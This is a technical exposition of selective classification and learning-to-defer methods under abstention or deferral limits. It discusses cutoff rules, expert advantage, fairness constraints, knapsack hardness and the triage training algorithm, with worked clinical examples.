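The deviation depends on which cases the model answers together, so it is not a sum of separate losses. Suppose the model gives a 30% risk to two equally common kinds of patient, whose true risks are 10% and 50%. If it answers for both, 30% of these patients develop cancer, as stated. If it answers for only one kind, the stated risk is wrong by 20 percentage points. A weakness of the goal is that the average can be right while the figure is wrong for every patient. Fisch and colleagues acknowledge that their measure ignores such differences between subpopulations.

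The selector is a small network that receives the model's confidence and several measures of how unusual the input is. Its training loss is computed over pairs of accepted inputs with similar stated probabilities, and is high when both have large squared errors. This loss is an upper bound on a calibration measure, and it penalises some well-calibrated predictions. The expected squared error is 0.21 for a correctly stated risk of 30% and about 0.01 for a correctly stated risk of 1%, so the selector may still favour clear-cut cases to some extent. The same selector can be used under several deferral limits by changing the cutoff.

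Fisch and colleagues tested the method on corrupted photographs and on lung scans from a hospital that had not supplied training data. They trained the selector on artificially altered photographs and on scans resampled to vary the mix of hospitals, to prepare it for such changes. Calibration error, averaged over coverages, was 18% to 25% lower than with standard methods such as selecting by confidence. The lung results were noisier, with only 1,337 test scans.

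Selecting by confidence also had a drawback in the lung data. The most confident predictions were mainly for patients with a risk near zero. At 90% coverage, a disproportionate share of the patients the model did not assess went on to develop cancer. With the calibrated selector, patients who later developed cancer were also more likely than others to go unassessed, but the imbalance was smaller.

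### Forecasts over several time steps

A forecaster may predict several future steps at once, such as the next ten days of weather. The losses at each step still add up, but users often need an unbroken run of predictions, so the model can't choose each step separately. Stradiotti, Devos and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded-Abstention Multi-horion Time series Forecasting*, consider three settings:

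- **Full abstention:** the model gives the whole forecast or none of it.
- **Partial abstention:** the forecast starts at the first step and may stop early.
- **Interval abstention:** the forecast may cover any unbroken stretch.

The limit applies to steps. With H steps per series and a target coverage of c, the model must predict at least cH steps per series on average, though it can withhold all predictions for an individual series. The aim is to minimise the average loss per predicted step.

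Let ρ_t be the expected loss at step t, given the series so far. Under full abstention, the standard cutoff rule applies to whole series, with the total of ρ_t over all steps as the risk. Under partial abstention, the model chooses the end point e that minimises

ρ₁ + … + ρ_e − γe

Here γ, the reward for each predicted step, is the sum of the lowest achievable average loss and a multiplier for the coverage requirement. Under interval abstention, the model minimises the same difference over all start and end points. Both results assume that the expected losses vary continuously, which rules out ties.

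The table applies these rules to three invented series with four steps each. To make the settings comparable, the reward is 3 per step in all of them, although in practice each would have its own value. Full abstention therefore accepts a series if its total risk is below 12.

| Risk at steps 1 to 4 | Separate cutoff per step | Full | Partial | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 2, 2 | 1, 3 and 4 | All | All | All |
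| 1, 2, 4, 6 | 1 and 2 | None | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 |
| 6, 4, 2, 1 | 3 and 4 | None | None | 3 and 4 |

In the first series, the risk of step 2 exceeds its reward, but the model includes it to reach steps 3 and 4. So Stradiotti and colleagues' informal description, that a forecast continues only while the next step's risk is below γ, is not quite right. The third series resembles traffic just after a crash, when the next hour is harder to predict than the one after it.

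In practice, a network predicts both the series and its own squared error at each step. The method then searches for the value of γ that gives the required coverage on separate series. If no single value does, it chooses at random between the two nearest ones.

Stradiotti and colleagues tested coverages from 70% to 95% on 24 datasets. Their full-abstention method had a lower risk than three existing uncertainty measures on 22 of them. On average, its risk was 14% lower than with two of the measures and 19% lower than with the third. Part of this gap may come from better forecasts, because the competing networks used different training losses. Partial abstention reduced risk by another 7%, and interval abstention by a further 2%. Uncertainty usually grows with time, so the best interval usually starts at the first step. But on one dataset where interval abstention helped noticeably, the best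 interval started later in nearly 40% of the test series.

These reductions partly reflect which steps the model answers, since partial abstention can meet the same coverage by dropping distant steps, which are usually harder. Partial abstention is less useful to someone who needs the forecast for day ten.

### Groups of people

A single cutoff can reduce the overall error rate while leaving one group worse off. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, using five datasets in which models tend to rely on a misleading cue. They grouped cases by the combination of correct label and cue. In one set of chest X-rays, for example, a model can learn to recognise the tube used to treat fluid around the lung instead of the fluid itself. It then misses patients with fluid but no tube, who may not yet be diagnosed.

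Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the models abstained more, but the group with the lowest initial accuracy benefited less or not at all. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, lowering coverage from 100% to 50% raised this group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the next-worst group's from 77% to 95%. On a hair-colour task with celebrity photographs, where the worst group was typically blond men, its accuracy fell as the model abstained more. On the other three datasets, including the X-rays, the worst group's accuracy rose at some coverages and fell at others.

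Jones and colleagues explain this with the margin, which is the model's confidence if its answer is right and minus its confidence if the answer is wrong. Abstaining removes cases with margins near zero and leaves both tails of the distribution. They prove that for a broad class of symmetric margin distributions, accuracy rises with abstention if it starts at 50% or more, and falls otherwise. For example, if margins in two groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and means of 1 and −0.25, answering only when confidence is at least 1 raises accuracy from 84% to 96% in the first group and lowers it from 40% to 32% in the second.

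Training can reduce the problem. Jones and colleagues used group DRO, which minimises the highest loss of any group. The resulting models had similar accuracy across groups before abstaining, and the worst group's accuracy then improved as coverage fell. The method requires group labels during training.

Another possible remedy is a separate limit for each group. It would not work for the groups in this study, because they depend on the correct label, which nobody knows when a case arrives. A hospital could instead set separate limits by age, sex or location. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) cites a theoretical analysis of the rate-limited problem with a fairness constraint by Schreuder and Chzhen (2021).

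If the only added requirement is a limit for each group, the exchange argument applies within each group, and the best rule has one cutoff per group. Overall error rises if these cutoffs differ, because an abstention then avoids more errors in one group than in another. Suppose the patients in the clinic's four risk groups, A to D, come from two equally large sites, north and south. In the north, 60% of patients are in A, 30% in B, 8% in C and 2% in D. In the south, the shares are 20%, 30%, 32% and 18%.

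| | One 20% limit overall | 20% limit at each site |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention rate, north | 6% | 20% |
| Abstention rate, south | 34% | 20% |
| Selective risk, north | 5.5% | 4.0% |
| Selective risk, south | 11.2% | 13.6% |
| Joint error, both sites | 6.3% | 7.05% |

Equal abstention rates raise joint error by 0.75 percentage points. They also widen the accuracy gap between the sites, because reviewers now take cases from B in the north while the model answers harder cases from C in the south.

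Whether equal rates are fairer therefore depends on what happens after the model abstains. If a specialist then examines the patient carefully, the single limit gives southern patients more of this useful service than equal rates would. If the patient waits weeks for an answer, the single limit puts most of the delay on southern patients. The example also assumes accurate risk estimates. If the model is overconfident about southern patients, a single cutoff sends too few of them to reviewers, and a separate limit can correct this.

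Lenders and colleagues propose abstaining on individual predictions that look unfair. Their method, IFAC, first searches for subgroups that receive unfavourable predictions unusually often. For example, a model might predict a low income for 90% of Black people with a master's degree and for 40% of other people with that degree. For each person in such a subgroup, IFAC compares the outcomes of similar people inside and outside a favoured reference group, such as white men. If the difference is large, IFAC marks the prediction as unfair and shows reviewers the reason, so they can decide whether they agree.

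The user sets a target coverage and decides how many of the abstentions IFAC may use for unfair predictions. Each abstention used this way leaves one fewer for uncertain cases. In the original four-group example with a 20% limit, using one percentage point of the limit on cases with a 2% risk instead of cases from C would add 0.23 percentage points to joint error.

IFAC also automatically reverses predictions that are both unfair and uncertain, and some other unfair predictions when the target coverage leaves no room to abstain on all of them. Lenders and colleagues argue that the unfair, uncertain predictions are probably wrong anyway. But with two classes and accurate probabilities, even an uncertain prediction is right at least half the time, so reversing it cannot reduce the expected error. The argument is stronger if the model's probabilities are biased against the group or if the recorded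 outcomes reflect discrimination.

### Unfamiliar inputs

A classifier may receive out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike anything in its training data, such as a knee scan sent to a model for chest scans. If these inputs count toward the same handover limit as ordinary cases, they can use up much of it. Suppose 100 of a clinic's 1,000 scans show the wrong body part, the other 900 have the original mix of risk groups, and reviewers can take 200. If the system recognises every wrong scan, it hands over those 100, all 90 cases from D and 10 from C, and gets 77 of its 800 answers wrong. If it relies on confidence and is as confident on the wrong scans as on group A, it answers all of them and gets 152 of its 800 answers wrong.

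Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, formalise this trade-off. They minimise

(1 − c) · P_in(answered and wrong) + c · P_out(answered)

subject to a limit on the abstention rate over all inputs. P_in and P_out are probabilities among ordinary and out-of-distribution inputs, and c is the relative cost of answering the latter. The loss is still a sum over inputs, so the best rule still uses a cutoff. It abstains when a weighted sum of the conditional risk r(x) and the density ratio p_out(x)/p_in(x) exceeds a constant.

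The weights in this form change with the limit. An equivalent score needs no such adjustment. If π is the share of ordinary inputs and q(x) the probability that x is out-of-distribution, the score is

(1 − q(x)) · r(x) · (1 − c)/π + q(x) · c/(1 − π)

This is the expected loss from answering x. Narasimhan and colleagues use c = 0.75 in their main experiments, with equal numbers of both kinds of input. With these settings, an ordinary case with a 45% risk scores 0.225, while a case with a 2% risk but a 20% chance of being out-of-distribution scores 0.308. The system should therefore abstain on the second case first, even though the model is confident about it.

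Confidence alone can provide no information about whether an input belongs to an unknown class. Narasimhan and colleagues give an example in which all the known classes are equally likely for every input, so the model's confidence is always the same.

The density ratio is hard to estimate without knowing what unfamiliar inputs will look like. One of the new methods combines the model's confidence with an existing score for unfamiliarity. Another also trains on an unlabelled mixture of ordinary and unfamiliar inputs. For a network trained on CIFAR-100 and tested with house-number images mixed in, the loss per answered input, averaged over coverages, was 0.318 with confidence alone, 0.270 with the best version of an earlier heuristic called SIRC, and 0.204 with the best new method.

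On ImageNet, the result depended heavily on the unfamiliarity score. With one score, the combined rule beat confidence alone for five of eight kinds of unfamiliar image. It reduced the loss from 0.241 to 0.145 for celebrity portraits but raised it from 0.325 to 0.378 for images from ImageNet-O. With another score, the combined rule did worse than confidence alone for all eight kinds. A developer should therefore test the unfamiliarity score on several kinds of unusual input before using it to choose which cases to hand over.

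## Deferring to a fallible expert under a limit

A fallible expert's mistakes count in the result, so the system should use a limited number of deferrals on the cases where the expert improves most on the model. These may not be the cases where the model is least certain. The expert may also do worse than the model on some cases, so the best rule can leave part of a high limit unused.

### System loss and expert advantage

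Write r(x) for the model's conditional risk, as before, and e(x) for the expected loss of the expert's decision on input x. If g(x) is again the probability that the model answers, the system loss is

S = E[r(X) · g(X) + e(X) · (1 − g(X))]

With a loss of 1 for each wrong decision, S is the probability that the final decision is wrong, whoever makes it. The expert advantage is a(x) = r(x) − e(x), the model's expected loss minus the expert's. Substituting it gives

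S = E[r(X)] − E[a(X) · (1 − g(X))]

The first term is the loss of a model that answers everything, and the second is the loss that deferral avoids.

The expert's loss e(x) must average over the decisions experts might make. Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, show that replacing the experts' answers with a single typical answer gives a biased estimate of the system loss. With squared error, for example, the estimate leaves out the variance of the answers. Suppose seven in ten radiologists correctly see a tumour on a scan. The majority opinion is right, but if the scan goes to one radiologist chosen at random, e(x) is 0.3.

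Without a limit, each input contributes separately to the second term, so the best rule defers wherever a(x) is positive. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, 2026) trace this rule to a 2020 paper by Mozannar and Sontag. In a classification task, the rule defers when the expert is more likely than the model to be right.

The exchange argument for abstention also applies to deferral under a limit δ, with a(x) in place of r(x). The best rule therefore defers the inputs with the largest positive advantages until it reaches the limit or no positive advantages remain.

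### The formula for the cutoff

Okati and colleagues state this as a theorem for any fixed model. The best rule defers x if a(x) > t and otherwise lets the model answer, where t is the value of u ≥ 0 that minimises

uδ + E[max(a(X) − u, 0)]

The formula comes from putting a price u on each deferral. For any rule that defers at most a fraction δ of inputs,

E[a(X) · (1 − g(X))] = E[(a(X) − u) · (1 − g(X))] + u · E[1 − g(X)] ≤ E[max(a(X) − u, 0)] + uδ

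The left-hand side is the loss that deferral avoids. The right-hand side doesn't depend on the rule, so every nonnegative multiplier gives an upper bound on the loss that deferral can avoid, and t gives the lowest bound. A rule reaches this bound if it defers every case with an advantage above t and no case with an advantage below t, and if either it uses the whole limit or t = 0.

As u rises, the bound changes at a rate of δ − P(a(X) > u). At the minimum, this rate is normally zero, so exactly a fraction δ of inputs have an advantage above the cutoff t. If fewer than a fraction δ have a positive advantage, the bound rises from u = 0, so t is 0. The rule is then the same as without a limit.

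### The four groups with a fallible expert

Suppose the expert in the four-group example errs on 5% of cases in A, 2% in B, 5% in C and 40% in D. The rate in D could be high because many of those scans are unclear to anyone.

| Group | Share | Model's error | Expert's error | Expert advantage | Errors avoided by deferring the group, per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 2% | 5% | −3 points | −12 |
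| B | 30% | 10% | 2% | 8 points | 24 |
| C | 20% | 25% | 5% | 20 points | 40 |
| D | 10% | 45% | 40% | 5 points | 5 |

The model alone gets 133 of 1,000 cases wrong, and the expert alone would get 76 wrong. Without a limit, the best system defers B, C and D, which make up 60% of cases, and gets 64 wrong.

With a 20% limit, the system should defer only C. The cutoff formula gives the same answer. The bound on the error that deferral can avoid is 0.049 at a penalty of 0.05 per deferral, and it reaches its minimum of 0.040 at any penalty from 0.08 to 0.20. Deferral can therefore avoid at most 4 percentage points of error, and deferring C avoids exactly that much. The table compares this rule with other ways of using the expert.

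| Cases deferred | Share deferred | System error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 13.3% |
| Those the expert finds easiest (two thirds of B) | 20% | 11.7% |
| A random third of B, C and D | 20% | 11.0% |
| Those the model is least sure of (D and half of C) | 20% | 10.8% |
| Those with the largest expert advantage (C) | 20% | 9.3% |
| All with a positive expert advantage (B, C and D) | 60% | 6.4% |
| All | 100% | 7.6% |

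Deferring D and half of C was the best rule for abstention. With a fallible expert, it raises system error by 1.5 percentage points compared with deferring all of C, because half of the expert's time goes to D, where the expert hardly improves on the model.

### When the model's confidence is enough

Ranking by confidence needs no information about the expert, so it is useful to know when it selects the right cases to defer. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, study this for cascades, in which a first model either answers an input or passes it to a second model that uses more compute. They prove that the first model's confidence is enough at every deferral rate if it ranks inputs in the same order as the first model's chance of being right minus the second's. This holds, for example, if the second model is equally reliable on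 every input. If the expert in the example erred on 5% of cases in every group, its advantage would be 40 percentage points in D, 20 in C and 5 in B, and the least confident cases would be the right ones to defer.

For a single limit, it is enough for the two rankings to put the same cases above the cutoff. At a 60% limit, B, C and D are deferred under both rankings.

Jitkrittum and colleagues identify three situations in which confidence can be a poor guide to when to defer. The second model may be a specialist that does well only on some kinds of input, and it may do even worse than the first model on the cases the first model doubts. Some labels may be random, in which case neither model can do better than chance and deferring wastes a use of the more expensive model. Or the relation between inputs and labels may have changed since training, so the first model's confidence is no longer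 reliable. Group D resembles the case of random labels, since both the model and the expert do badly on it.

Confidence also becomes a better guide if the model's errors do more harm than the expert's. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) multiplies the model's loss by a factor λ to account for this difference, which could arise, for instance, because people find automated mistakes harder to notice and correct. With λ = 2, the weighted advantage is 0.50 in D and 0.45 in C, so the system should defer D first. Below λ = 1.75, it should defer C before D. As λ grows, the expert's errors matter relatively less, and the rule approaches the one for plain abstention.

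### An early test on eye photographs

Before Okati and colleagues proved their theorem, Raghu and colleagues had ranked cases by the difference between human and model error. The task was to decide from photographs of the back of the eye whether a patient with diabetes had retinal damage that needed a specialist. Individual doctors were wrong about 5.5% of the time and the algorithm about 4%. The best division of the work between them reduced the error to about 3.5%.

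Part of this gain came from second opinions. Raghu and colleagues limited the doctors' total effort instead of the number of photographs they could see. If the algorithm took half the photographs, each remaining photograph could go to twice as many doctors. Under this kind of limit, the expert's error on a case depends on how many other cases the system defers, so the ranking of cases can change with that number.

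They estimated the difference in error rates by training one network to predict the doctors' errors and another to predict the algorithm's. Ranking cases by the algorithm's uncertainty alone also beat full automation and doctors working alone, but by less. Ranking by the true difference did much better than ranking by the predicted one, so most of the possible gain depended on better estimates.

### Slack limits

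With a 70% limit, the system in the four-group example still defers only B, C and D, because the expert does worse than the model on A. Ten percentage points of the limit go unused. If the clinic treated the 70% as a quota and filled it with a quarter of group A, system error would rise from 6.4% to 6.7%.

Under plain abstention, a limit almost always binds, because abstaining on more cases can keep lowering joint error until the remaining answers carry no risk. The table shows how much handing over each extra case would reduce error.

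| Current limit | Abstention: joint error avoided per extra case | Deferral: system error avoided per extra case |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 10% to 20% | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 20% to 30% | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| 30% to 50% | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 50% to 60% | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Above 60% | 0.02 | 0 |

A clinic deciding how many reviewers to hire should use the last column. At a 20% limit, reducing the whole system's errors by one takes about twelve more deferrals, not the four implied by the abstention column.

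Limits can be slack on real data too. Raghu and colleagues estimated that doctors were more reliable than the algorithm on only about 5% of the eye photographs. If each deferred photograph went to a single doctor, any limit above about 5% would be slack.

Okati and colleagues found one example of a binding limit and one of a slack limit. They tested their method on tweets that people had sorted into hate speech, offensive language and neither, and on photographs of galaxies that volunteers had sorted by shape. When they allowed the system to defer everything, it deferred almost all the tweets but kept some of the galaxies for the model. However, they treated the most common human answer as correct, which gave the people a built-in advantage over the model. The galaxy result is therefore stronger evidence of a slack limit than the tweet result is of a binding one.

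In the same tests, error was lowest at a limit of 80% for the tweets and 60% for the galaxies. With the exact rule, loosening the limit cannot raise the expected error, so the higher error at looser limits must come from imperfect training and estimation, or from chance in the test data.

### How one deferral displaces another

Under a binding limit, deferring one case means not deferring another. Deferring a case from B avoids 0.08 expected errors if the expert has time to spare. At a 20% limit, it replaces deferring a case from C, which would have avoided 0.20, so the expected number of errors rises by 0.12.

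The expert should therefore not receive every case they would handle better. At the 20% limit, the model answers all of B and D even though the expert is more accurate on both. A patient in B could fairly point out that the expert would be one-fifth as likely as the model to make a mistake. The system keeps this patient's scan because the expert can prevent more errors on other cases.

Training a system without a limit and then rationing the expert's time is also wasteful. In the example, the system would choose B, C and D and send a random third of those cases to the expert. System error would then be 11.0%, higher than if the system ranked cases by the model's confidence alone. *Nonparametric Bayesian Policy Learning* (2026) also rations scarce treatments at random, but accounts for the rationing when choosing whom to select. If a rule selects more people than the capacity allows, its estimated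 benefit shrinks in proportion. Under this criterion, selecting C alone lowers error by 4 percentage points and selecting B, C and D lowers it by 2.3, so the system would choose C.

A penalty for each deferral can have the same effect as a limit. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) uses a penalty c, and its best rule for a fixed model defers when the model's expected loss exceeds the expert's by more than c. With any penalty between 0.08 and 0.20, the example system defers only C. The penalty that matches a limit is the cutoff t, or zero if the limit is slack. As with abstention, the penalty that matches a given limit depends on the population.

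Suppose C shrinks from 20% of cases to 10%, while A grows from 40% to 50%. A system with a 20% limit now defers all of C and a third of B. The model and the expert are as accurate on B as before, but some of its patients now see the expert because C, which takes priority, no longer fills the limit. Without a limit, every patient in B would see the expert both before and after the change.

A larger number of difficult cases doesn't always change the rule, though. In the earlier example where D grew to 30% of cases, its patients filled the abstention limit. With this expert, the system still defers only C, because the expert's advantage is smaller on D regardless of the group's size. If the clinic then hired a specialist who erred on only 5% of cases in D, the advantage there would rise to 40 points, and the system would defer only cases in D.

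### Information that only the expert has

The system has to decide whether to defer before the expert has looked at the case. The expert often has information the model lacks, for instance from questioning the patient. Nalisnick and colleagues point out that such information is the only way an expert can beat the best possible classifier that uses x alone. But it also makes the expert's advantage harder to know.

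The expert has information, z, that the system can't observe, so the system has to use the expert's average error over all the values z might take for a given x. Without a limit on deferral, using the average doesn't increase the error if the expert is better than the model for every likely value of z, or worse for every one. If the expert is better for some values and worse for others, even the best rule based on x alone makes mistakes that knowing z would prevent.

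Under a limit, the system compares the expert's advantage over the model with the cutoff. Suppose that half the patients in D have a symptom that the expert would discover by asking. The expert errs on 10% of these patients and on 70% of the others in D, while the model errs on 45% of both. The expert's average error in D is still 40%, so the estimated advantage is 5 points and the system defers no patients in D. If the system had data on the symptom, the estimated advantage for patients who have it would be 35 points. The system would then defer them, along with three quarters of C, and system error would fall from 9.3% to 8.55%. The clinic could provide this data by having a nurse record the symptom before the system decides.

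The system doesn't need to know the expert's exact error rate on every input. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that, without a limit and without ties, the estimate of that rate only has to be fine enough to separate the inputs where the expert is better than the model from the rest. Obtaining such estimates under a limit is a harder problem for training.

### Ties and indivisible groups

Okati and colleagues describe the best rule as a deterministic cutoff, which is easy to compute. Charusaie and Samadi (2024), in *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems*, prove that finding the best deterministic rule under a deferral limit is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large instance quickly. The two results are compatible because the cutoff is exact only if it doesn't fall within a tie.

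The rule in Okati and colleagues' theorem defers inputs whose advantage is strictly above the threshold t. The proof finds the best t but doesn't cover inputs whose advantage equals t. With a 10% limit in the four-group example, the only t that minimises the bound is 0.20, the advantage in group C. No group has a larger advantage, so the strict rule defers nobody. With a 20% limit, any t from 0.08 to 0.20 minimises the bound, but the strict rule still defers nobody if the calculation returns 0.20.

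Charusaie and Samadi give a more extreme case, in which the expert is always right and the inputs contain no information about which of two classes is correct. The model is wrong half the time, so the expert's advantage is 0.5 on every input. The deferral threshold is also 0.5, so the strict rule defers no inputs and half of all decisions are wrong. With a 20% limit, deferring any fifth of the inputs would reduce the error to 40%.

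As with tied risks under abstention, the choice doesn't have to be random. If the inputs vary continuously, any fixed region that contains 20% of them works, although a cutoff on the advantage alone can't define that region.

The hard problems are those in which the inputs form distinct groups and the system must treat all members of a group alike. Charusaie and Samadi prove this by translating the knapsack problem, which is to choose items with the greatest total value without exceeding a weight limit, into a deferral problem. Each item becomes a group of inputs, and the expert never errs. A group's share of the population is proportional to the item's weight, and the model's error rate in the group is proportional to the item's value per unit of weight. Deferring the group therefore uses up the limit in proportion to the item's weight and avoids errors in proportion to its value. A fast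 method for finding the best groups to defer would also solve the knapsack problem quickly, and the knapsack problem is NP-hard.

The four groups already show the effect. In the table, the strict cutoff is chosen correctly at the 20% limit.

| Limit | Strict cutoff | Best choice of whole groups | Best rule that can split groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13.3% (nobody) | 12.8% (D) | 11.3% (half of C) |
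| 20% | 9.3% (C) | 9.3% (C) | 9.3% (C) |
| 30% | 9.3% (C) | 8.8% (C and D) | 8.5% (C and a third of B) |
| 40% | 9.3% (C) | 8.8% (C and D) | 7.7% (C and two thirds of B) |

At a 30% limit, the best choice of whole groups includes D but not B. B has the larger advantage, but it is too large for the part of the limit that remains. No single cutoff on the advantage gives this choice. With four groups, a clinic can check all 16 combinations, but the number doubles with each additional group.

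The hardness result concerns the worst case and is less of an obstacle in practice. Standard knapsack methods are fast if, for example, all the shares are whole percentages. The best rule that can split groups needs to split at most one of them. Leaving that whole group with the model raises system error by at most the group's share times its advantage, which is tiny if every group is small.

Charusaie and Samadi prove a similar result for a set of n past cases with different inputs and equal weights. Ranking the cases by advantage gives the best deterministic choice, and its average loss is within 1/n of the best randomized rule's. With 1,000 cases, the difference is at most one error. The test in their printed algorithm is reversed, so the algorithm defers every case with an advantage when there are more of them than the limit allows. It should defer only the top-ranked cases in that situation.

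*Who Should Predict?* contains a different hardness result, which does not involve a limit. It concerns linear rules, which separate inputs with a straight line or its equivalent in higher dimensions. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no fast method is guaranteed to find a linear classifier and linear deferral rule that together do noticeably better than chance, even if some such pair makes no errors. This problem is hard because the rules must be linear, whereas Charusaie and Samadi allow any rule and their problem is hard because the groups have uneven sizes.

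### The generalised Neyman-Pearson solution

Allowing the system to decide at random removes the knapsack difficulty, because it can then defer part of a group. For n groups with shares pᵢ and advantages aᵢ, the system chooses the fraction qᵢ of each group to defer:

maximise Σ pᵢaᵢqᵢ subject to Σ pᵢqᵢ ≤ δ and 0 ≤ qᵢ ≤ 1

This is a linear programme, a problem in which the goal and the constraints are weighted sums of the unknowns. If each qᵢ had to be 0 or 1, it would be a knapsack problem again. With fractions allowed, the solution is to hand over groups in descending order of advantage until the limit is reached, splitting the last group if necessary, as the abstention rule splits ties. At a 30% limit, C uses 20 percentage points, and the remaining 10 cover a third of B.

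Charusaie and Samadi treat the choice of label and the choice to defer as one decision. With L classes, the system has L + 1 options for each input, and it chooses a probability for each option. Let M be the expert's decision. Two lists describe the options:

- ψ₀(x) = [P(Y = 1 | x), …, P(Y = L | x), P(M = Y | x)], the chance that each option leads to a correct decision
- ψ₁(x) = [0, …, 0, 1], the amount of the deferral limit that each option uses

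The system maximises the average of ψ₀ over its choices while keeping the average of ψ₁ at or below δ. The solution is to pick the option with the highest value of ψ₀(x) − kψ₁(x), for a suitable number k, and to divide ties so that the limit holds exactly. For a deferral limit, this means deferring when

P(M = Y | x) − k > max P(y | x)

The rule is therefore the same cutoff on expert advantage, with k equal to t. As with abstention, the limit alone doesn't change the best labels.

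The original Neyman-Pearson lemma covers tests with two options, to reject a hypothesis or not, and one cap on how often they reject a true hypothesis. Charusaie and Samadi extend it to any number of options and caps. Each cap adds a list ψᵢ and a multiplier kᵢ, and the system picks the option with the highest value of ψ₀ − k₁ψ₁ − k₂ψ₂ and so on. If the caps lie strictly inside the achievable range, every best rule that meets them exactly has this form, except on inputs with a total probability of zero.

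A negative multiplier means that the limit is slack, so the system would do better by deferring fewer cases than the limit allows. In the four-group example, deferring exactly 70% of cases would require taking some from A, where the advantage is −3 points, so the multiplier k would be −0.03.

The single-cap theorem's formula for finding k contains a misprint. It averages ψ₀, the accuracy, instead of ψ₁, the use of the limit. The paper's algorithm correctly uses ψ₁.

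### Adding a fairness constraint

A deferral system can treat groups unequally even if the model and the expert each treat them equally. Charusaie and Samadi give an example with two demographic groups, each containing two equally common kinds of applicant, all of whom deserve a positive decision. In the first group, the model is right about one kind and the expert about the other. In the second group, both are right about the same kind and wrong about the other. Alone, each approves half the applicants in each group. The most accurate deferral system approves everyone in the first group but only half of the second.

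The effect of a fairness constraint on the rule depends on what it equalises. *Who Should Predict?* requires the system's error rate to be the same for every group. The multiplier for such a constraint weights errors in some groups more heavily than in others. If the weights are positive, the best labels stay the same, and the system defers when the group's weight times the expert's advantage exceeds a common cutoff, so each group has its own cutoff on the advantage.

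In the earlier example, the two sites are equally large and riskier cases are more common in the south. If the system defers all of C under a 20% limit, system error is 5.5% in the north and 13.1% in the south. The two rates cannot be exactly equal without deliberate mistakes in the north, because even if every deferred case came from the south, the error rate would be about 12.5% there and 7.1% in the north.

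A looser requirement, narrowing the gap from 7.6 to 7 points, is feasible if the system gives southern errors two and a half times the weight of northern ones. This shifts deferrals equal to about 1% of all cases from the north's share of C to the south's share of B. Overall error rises from 9.3% to 9.4%, because the expert avoids 0.20 errors per patient in the first group and 0.08 in the second.

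Demographic parity, which requires similar rates of positive decisions in each group, also changes the labels. The multiplier becomes a charge w on every positive decision, whoever makes it. The charge is above zero for the group that receives too many positive decisions and below zero for the other. Let p be the probability that the positive class is correct. When the model answers, it gives a positive label if p > (1 + w)/2 instead of p > 1/2. With a deferral limit whose cutoff is t, the system defers if

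P(M = Y | x) − w · P(M = 1 | x) − t > max(1 − p, p − w)

The expert's tendency to give positive decisions now matters as well as their accuracy. For example, suppose two people, one from each group, both have a p of 0.52. In each case, the expert would be right with probability 0.6 and would give a positive decision with probability 0.3. Without the fairness constraint, the expert advantage is 0.08 for both, so a cutoff of 0.05 would send both cases to the expert. The table shows what happens with charges of 0.10 and −0.10 and the same cutoff.

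| | Group with too many positive decisions | Other group |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a positive label | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| Value of a negative label | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Value of the expert's decision | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Gain from deferring | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| System's choice | Defer | Positive label |

The expert would probably make a negative decision, which helps meet the constraint in one group and makes it harder to meet in the other. The system therefore sends only one of two otherwise identical cases to the expert.

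Equality of opportunity compares positive decisions only among people whose true label is positive. The charge therefore applies to the probability of a correct positive decision, which is p for a positive label from the model and P(M = 1, Y = 1 | x) for the expert. Under either constraint, the charge affects both the labels and the deferrals, so a developer can't make the classifier fair first and then add a deferral rule. If the only constraint were a limit on deferrals, the developer could choose the labels and the deferral rule separately.

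## Learning a deferral rule that respects the limit

A limit on deferrals leaves the best predictions unchanged only if the model can give the best label in every case. A real model trades accuracy on some cases against accuracy on others, so the best model depends on which cases the expert will take. Those cases depend on the limit and on the model itself. Some methods build the limit into training and learn the model and the deferral rule together. Others train without a limit, then adjust the cutoff for deferral to meet it.

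### Why training on every case can be suboptimal

Okati and colleagues give a condition under which a model trained to answer every case is not the best one to use with deferral. They pair the best such model with its best deferral rule under the limit and average the gradient of the model's loss (how the loss changes with each parameter) over the deferred cases. If the average is not zero, another model of the same type has a lower system loss under the same limit.

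This is because the gradients over all cases sum to zero at the model's optimum. If the gradients over the deferred cases have a nonzero sum, the gradients over the retained cases have the opposite sum, so a small change in the parameters would reduce the loss on the retained cases.

Suppose a model has to predict the same number for every patient. The true value is 0 for 90% of patients and 10 for the rest. The prediction with the lowest squared error over all patients is 1. If a perfect expert takes the 10% with high values, the best prediction for the others is 0, but the model trained on everyone still predicts 1.

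As with plain abstention, accounting for the limit during training does not improve a model flexible enough to be optimal at every input, because its average gradient is zero at each input.

Okati and colleagues illustrate the gain with 72 artificial data points that alternate between two curves. The model can fit only one curve, and the expert's accuracy varies along the range. They set the limit to 100%, so it never restricts how many cases are handed over.

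| Model trained on | Deferral rule designed for | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| All points | No deferral | 0.0053 |
| All points | The same model | 0.0020 |
| Its own share | The model trained on all points | 0.0031 |
| Its own share | The same model | 0.0009 |

Specialised training more than halves the error, but only with the matching deferral rule. With the other rule, the specialised model has to make predictions on points it never learned to fit, and its error is higher than the general model's.

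### The triage algorithm

Okati and colleagues call deferral "triage". Their algorithm alternates between choosing the cases to defer and training the model on the rest. For a limit b, it works as follows:

1. Train the model on all the examples.
2. For each example, subtract the expert's loss from the model's loss. If several experts judged the example, use their average loss.
3. Sort the examples by this difference and retain the fraction 1 − b with the lowest values. If the model beats the expert on more examples than that, retain all of those.
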